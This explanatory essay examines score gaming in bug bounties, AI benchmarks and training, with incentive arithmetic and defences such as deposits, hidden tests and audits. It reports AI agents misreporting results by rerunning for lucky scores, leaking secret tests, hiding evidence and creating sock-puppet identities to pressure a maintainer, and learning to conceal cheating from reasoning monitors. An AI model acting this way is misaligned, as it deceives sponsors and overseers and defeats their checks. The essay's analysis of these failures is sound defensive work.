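Curl's maintainers see three behaviours that could be gaming: reporting ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, contriving ways to make curl misbehave, and rushing to search each published fix for more flaws.

Stenberg writes that it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem's severity. This could be a sign of deliberate exaggeration, since honest mistakes should sometimes understate severity too. It could also be because people who think a problem is minor usually file it as a bug, so the security team may never see the understated reports. Even experts find it hard to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. One Friday in April, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and then decided it was only a bug.

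The most one-sided reports came from Anthropic's free scanner, which exaggerated the severity of most of its findings although it had no bounty to win. *curl on OSS-Scanner* mentions 23 findings that the scanner labeled as ordinary bugs. If several of those turn out to be vulnerabilities, the scanner is bad at judging severity in general. If none do, it tends to exaggerate, perhaps because it was built to look for vulnerabilities.

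Exaggerating a flaw's severity can be profitable when the sponsor pays by severity. The curl project used to pay $500 for a low-severity flaw and $2,500 for a medium one. At those rates, a researcher with a 10% chance of passing off a low-severity flaw as medium would earn $700 on average by claiming medium, compared with $500 for an honest claim. If the sponsor halved the reward whenever it had to lower the claimed severity, the average for the exaggerated claim would fall to $475. A researcher who honestly thought a flaw was equally likely to be rated low or medium would still earn more on average by claiming medium.

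Reports about contrived combinations of curl's options are harder to classify. Some of these combinations fail every time, so any developer who tried one would notice at once. The reports describe real defects, and attackers also combine odd bugs, as XBOW did in its attack on Chrome. But finders get the same public credit for a vulnerability number whether or not the flaw could hurt anyone. Curl's decision to demand more evidence of harm is therefore a better response than accusing reporters of cheating.

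Variant mining, or searching each fix for related flaws, is mostly useful, because attackers can do the same. But if finding the original flaw costs $5,000 and finding a variant costs $50, a flat reward of $500 makes only the variant worth looking for. A flat reward also gives the original finder a reason to hold back related flaws and report them one by one. A sponsor could pay one larger reward for a complete set of related flaws and a small one for variants found after the fix.

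### Controlled tests of frontier models

In an experiment, researchers can see what an agent did as well as what it submitted. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way to train a language model. Epoch compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 35% of that method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

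Both agents reported better results than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the lucky ones. Their transcripts show that both had recognised that this would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. If a change has no effect and scores vary around the old average with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will typically be almost two points above that average.

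The write-ups also presented borrowed or ineffective ideas as new. The newer GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human paper in training, partly rebuilt the paper's method and didn't mention where the idea came from. Owen and Bye aren't sure how much of this was deliberate and how much was confusion. Either way, a sponsor needs someone to check every result.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed details of the secret tests, which is a more direct version of leaderboard probing. METR says the wording of the instructions can affect the rate. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond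 what users wanted in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, but still rarely.

How often agents game the score varies widely between tests. In 2025 METR caught OpenAI's o3 doing so in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of research tasks where it could see the scoring program, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a set of software tasks. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 test by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, gave models coding tasks with tests that contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by ignoring the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version.

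Skilled agents can also game the rules. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which three models tried to cut the training time of a small image-recognition program. Fable led on both speed and gaming.

These figures don't show that agents cheat more readily than people, because there are no matching figures for people on the same tasks. Human researchers also rerun experiments until they get a lucky result. A fair comparison would give 100 programmers and 100 agent runs the same task, the same reward and the same flaw in the scoring program. Until someone does that, it is safer to claim only that agents could submit more gamed work in total, even if they cheat less often. For example, if people send 100 submissions and game 10% of them, the sponsor has 10 bad ones to catch, but if agents send 5,000 and game only 2%, it has 100.

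### Christiano's argument and the replies

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called it a temporary fix in talks in Toronto in November 2026. According to Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, their reason is that training rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for helping, and more complex models are learning to game the grading.

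His example came from a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete its challenge, but the project's maintainer stood in the way. The agent hid evidence of its actions and created a second identity, which posed as a user of the software and argued that the request was reasonable. In another lecture, Christiano said that models can recognise when they are being tested and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

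Training favours gaming when a model can fool the grader more easily than it can do the task. If a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts and gets a wrong answer past the grader on 5%, four-fifths of the rewards go to real solutions. If it solves a harder problem on only 1% of its attempts and still fools the grader on 5%, five-sixths of the rewards go to wrong answers. So a grader that works well today can fail when developers move to harder tasks.

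Others think the problem is more manageable. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says in his talk *High-Compute Alignment & Control* that heavy reinforcement learning makes reward gaming worse, but he doesn't think it is a fundamentally different problem from the one developers already had. Christiano partly agrees about the near future. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better graders and fixes for known tricks to help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, is sympathetic and notes that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016.

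An Anthropic experiment from November 2025, reported in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, gives both sides some support. Researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways too. Safety training based on ordinary chats made it behave well in chats but not in agent tasks. The researchers could prevent the wider misbehaviour by stopping the cheating, using more varied safety training, or telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With the last method, the model still learned to cheat.

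### Fines, hidden tests and audits

Fines for false reports work well against mass submission if the sponsor can collect them, most simply from a deposit. The formula for deposits also gives the size of the fine, with p as the chance that reviewers wrongly accept a false report. With the earlier figures of a 1% chance, a $1,000 bounty and a $2 cost per report, a fine of just over $8 removes the profit from false reports. If reviewers accepted 10% of false reports, the fine would need to be about $109. Under the smaller fine, a researcher who is right half the time would lose about $8 per accepted report, which they could easily afford.

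Bans and shame are weaker penalties because people can escape both by opening a new account. Curl threatened to ban and publicly ridicule anyone who sent slop, but Stenberg still thought the bounty carried "little to no penalty" for annoying the team. AMR says curl adopted instant bans in May 2025 and that none of the first 20 reports it received in 2026 identified a real vulnerability.

Hidden tests are useful for contests and for training. In ImpossibleBench, cheating fell almost to zero when models couldn't see the tests, though the models also did worse on legitimate tasks. But Sol's trick in METR's evaluation shows that a secret test can leak if it runs the entrant's code and returns detailed results. To prevent this, an organiser can run the code in isolation, return only a score, and use a fresh set of tests for the final ranking. For security sponsors, the equivalent is Apple's captured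 flags, where guessing doesn't help.

Random deep audits could catch false reports that have already passed review. Suppose the operator with ten false payments used one account, and the sponsor reclaims everything if an audit catches even one of them. If the sponsor audits a share a of paid reports, the chance that all ten escape is

(1 − a)^10.

Auditing one report in ten leaves the operator a 35% chance of avoiding an audit, so the operator keeps about $3,500 on average, more than the $2,000 spent. Auditing one in five cuts the chance to 11% and the average to about $1,070, so the operator loses money. But if the operator spreads the payments over ten accounts, each audit reclaims only $1,000, and the operator keeps $8,000 on average even at the one-in-five rate. Auditors therefore need some way to link accounts to their owner.

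A sponsor also can't easily reclaim money from a stranger abroad. Delaying payment until after the audit would solve that, but honest researchers would have to wait too, which is hardest on those who live on their bounties. The sponsor could pay part of the reward at once and hold back the rest for a month or two. These figures only show how audits and delays would work in principle. Sponsors would need to try these measures to learn how many good researchers they drive away.

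Making operators liable for false reports would give them a reason to check their agents' work. Suing over three hours wasted on a false report isn't worth the trouble, so the platform would need to set a standard charge in its terms. The charge seems fair if the operator asked for exaggeration or kept a prompt that produced false reports because it made money. It is less fair if the gaming came from the model's training and the operator couldn't reasonably have noticed. In that case, the company that sold the agent could share the charge, which would also give it a reason to fix the model.

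### Agents that share a model or an owner

Agents can cause the same problems as colluders even if they never communicate. Two reviewers that run the same model may accept the same false reports. Similarly, paying crowd workers when their answers agree fails if they copy those answers from the same model.

A submitter can get false reports past a sponsor's filter when the filter runs on a model that anyone can use. Suppose the filter passes 10% of false reports. The submitter can run 1,000 of them through a copy of the filter and send only the 100 that pass. The sponsor's filter will then accept all of them. A sponsor should keep its filter's instructions private and vary the models it uses. It should also reproduce the reported flaw wherever possible, because a persuasive report can still describe an attack that doesn't work.

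Some agents have worked together. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they solved tasks. They made some edits under an administrator's name with one letter replaced by a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Moody objects to calling such agents "rogue" because the word makes them sound human and obscures other issues. In this case, OpenAI apparently knew about the incident for months before it became public.

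These agents weren't working for bounties, so the incidents don't show how often agents would collude over one. But they show that an agent can create a false identity without a person asking for it. This could matter at curl, where anyone can now comment publicly on the severity of a minor flaw. Ten accounts that support a reporter's claim may all belong to one operator or one agent, so maintainers should judge the arguments and ignore how many accounts make them.

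### Training and markets made up of agents

Bounty payments influence which prompts and tools operators keep, but they don't change the model itself. Training does, so a trick that earns high scores in training can affect everything the model later does, as Anthropic's experiment showed. Payments would also change the model if a company such as XBOW trained an agent on which reports earned money. Each false report that a sponsor paid for would then train the agent to write more like it.

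A laboratory has a big advantage over a bounty sponsor because it can read everything the model wrote while working, and the sponsor sees only the finished report. Epoch found the lucky reruns by reading that work. But punishing a model for what this reveals is risky. When OpenAI researchers trained a model in 2025 not to write about cheating in its reasoning, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Deposits and legal liability have no obvious equivalent in training, since a model has no money to lose. Hidden tests and careful audits of a random sample carry over to training much better.

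Selection could be much faster in a market where agents also do the buying. A company might let its agent hire other agents to collect data or test software, and approve their work without human review. Sellers could then try thousands of variations and learn within minutes which ones the buying agent accepts. The better-paid prompt in the earlier example took three months to spread, but in this market it could take an hour. The company could limit the damage by capping how much its agent may spend before a person inspects a random sample of its purchases.
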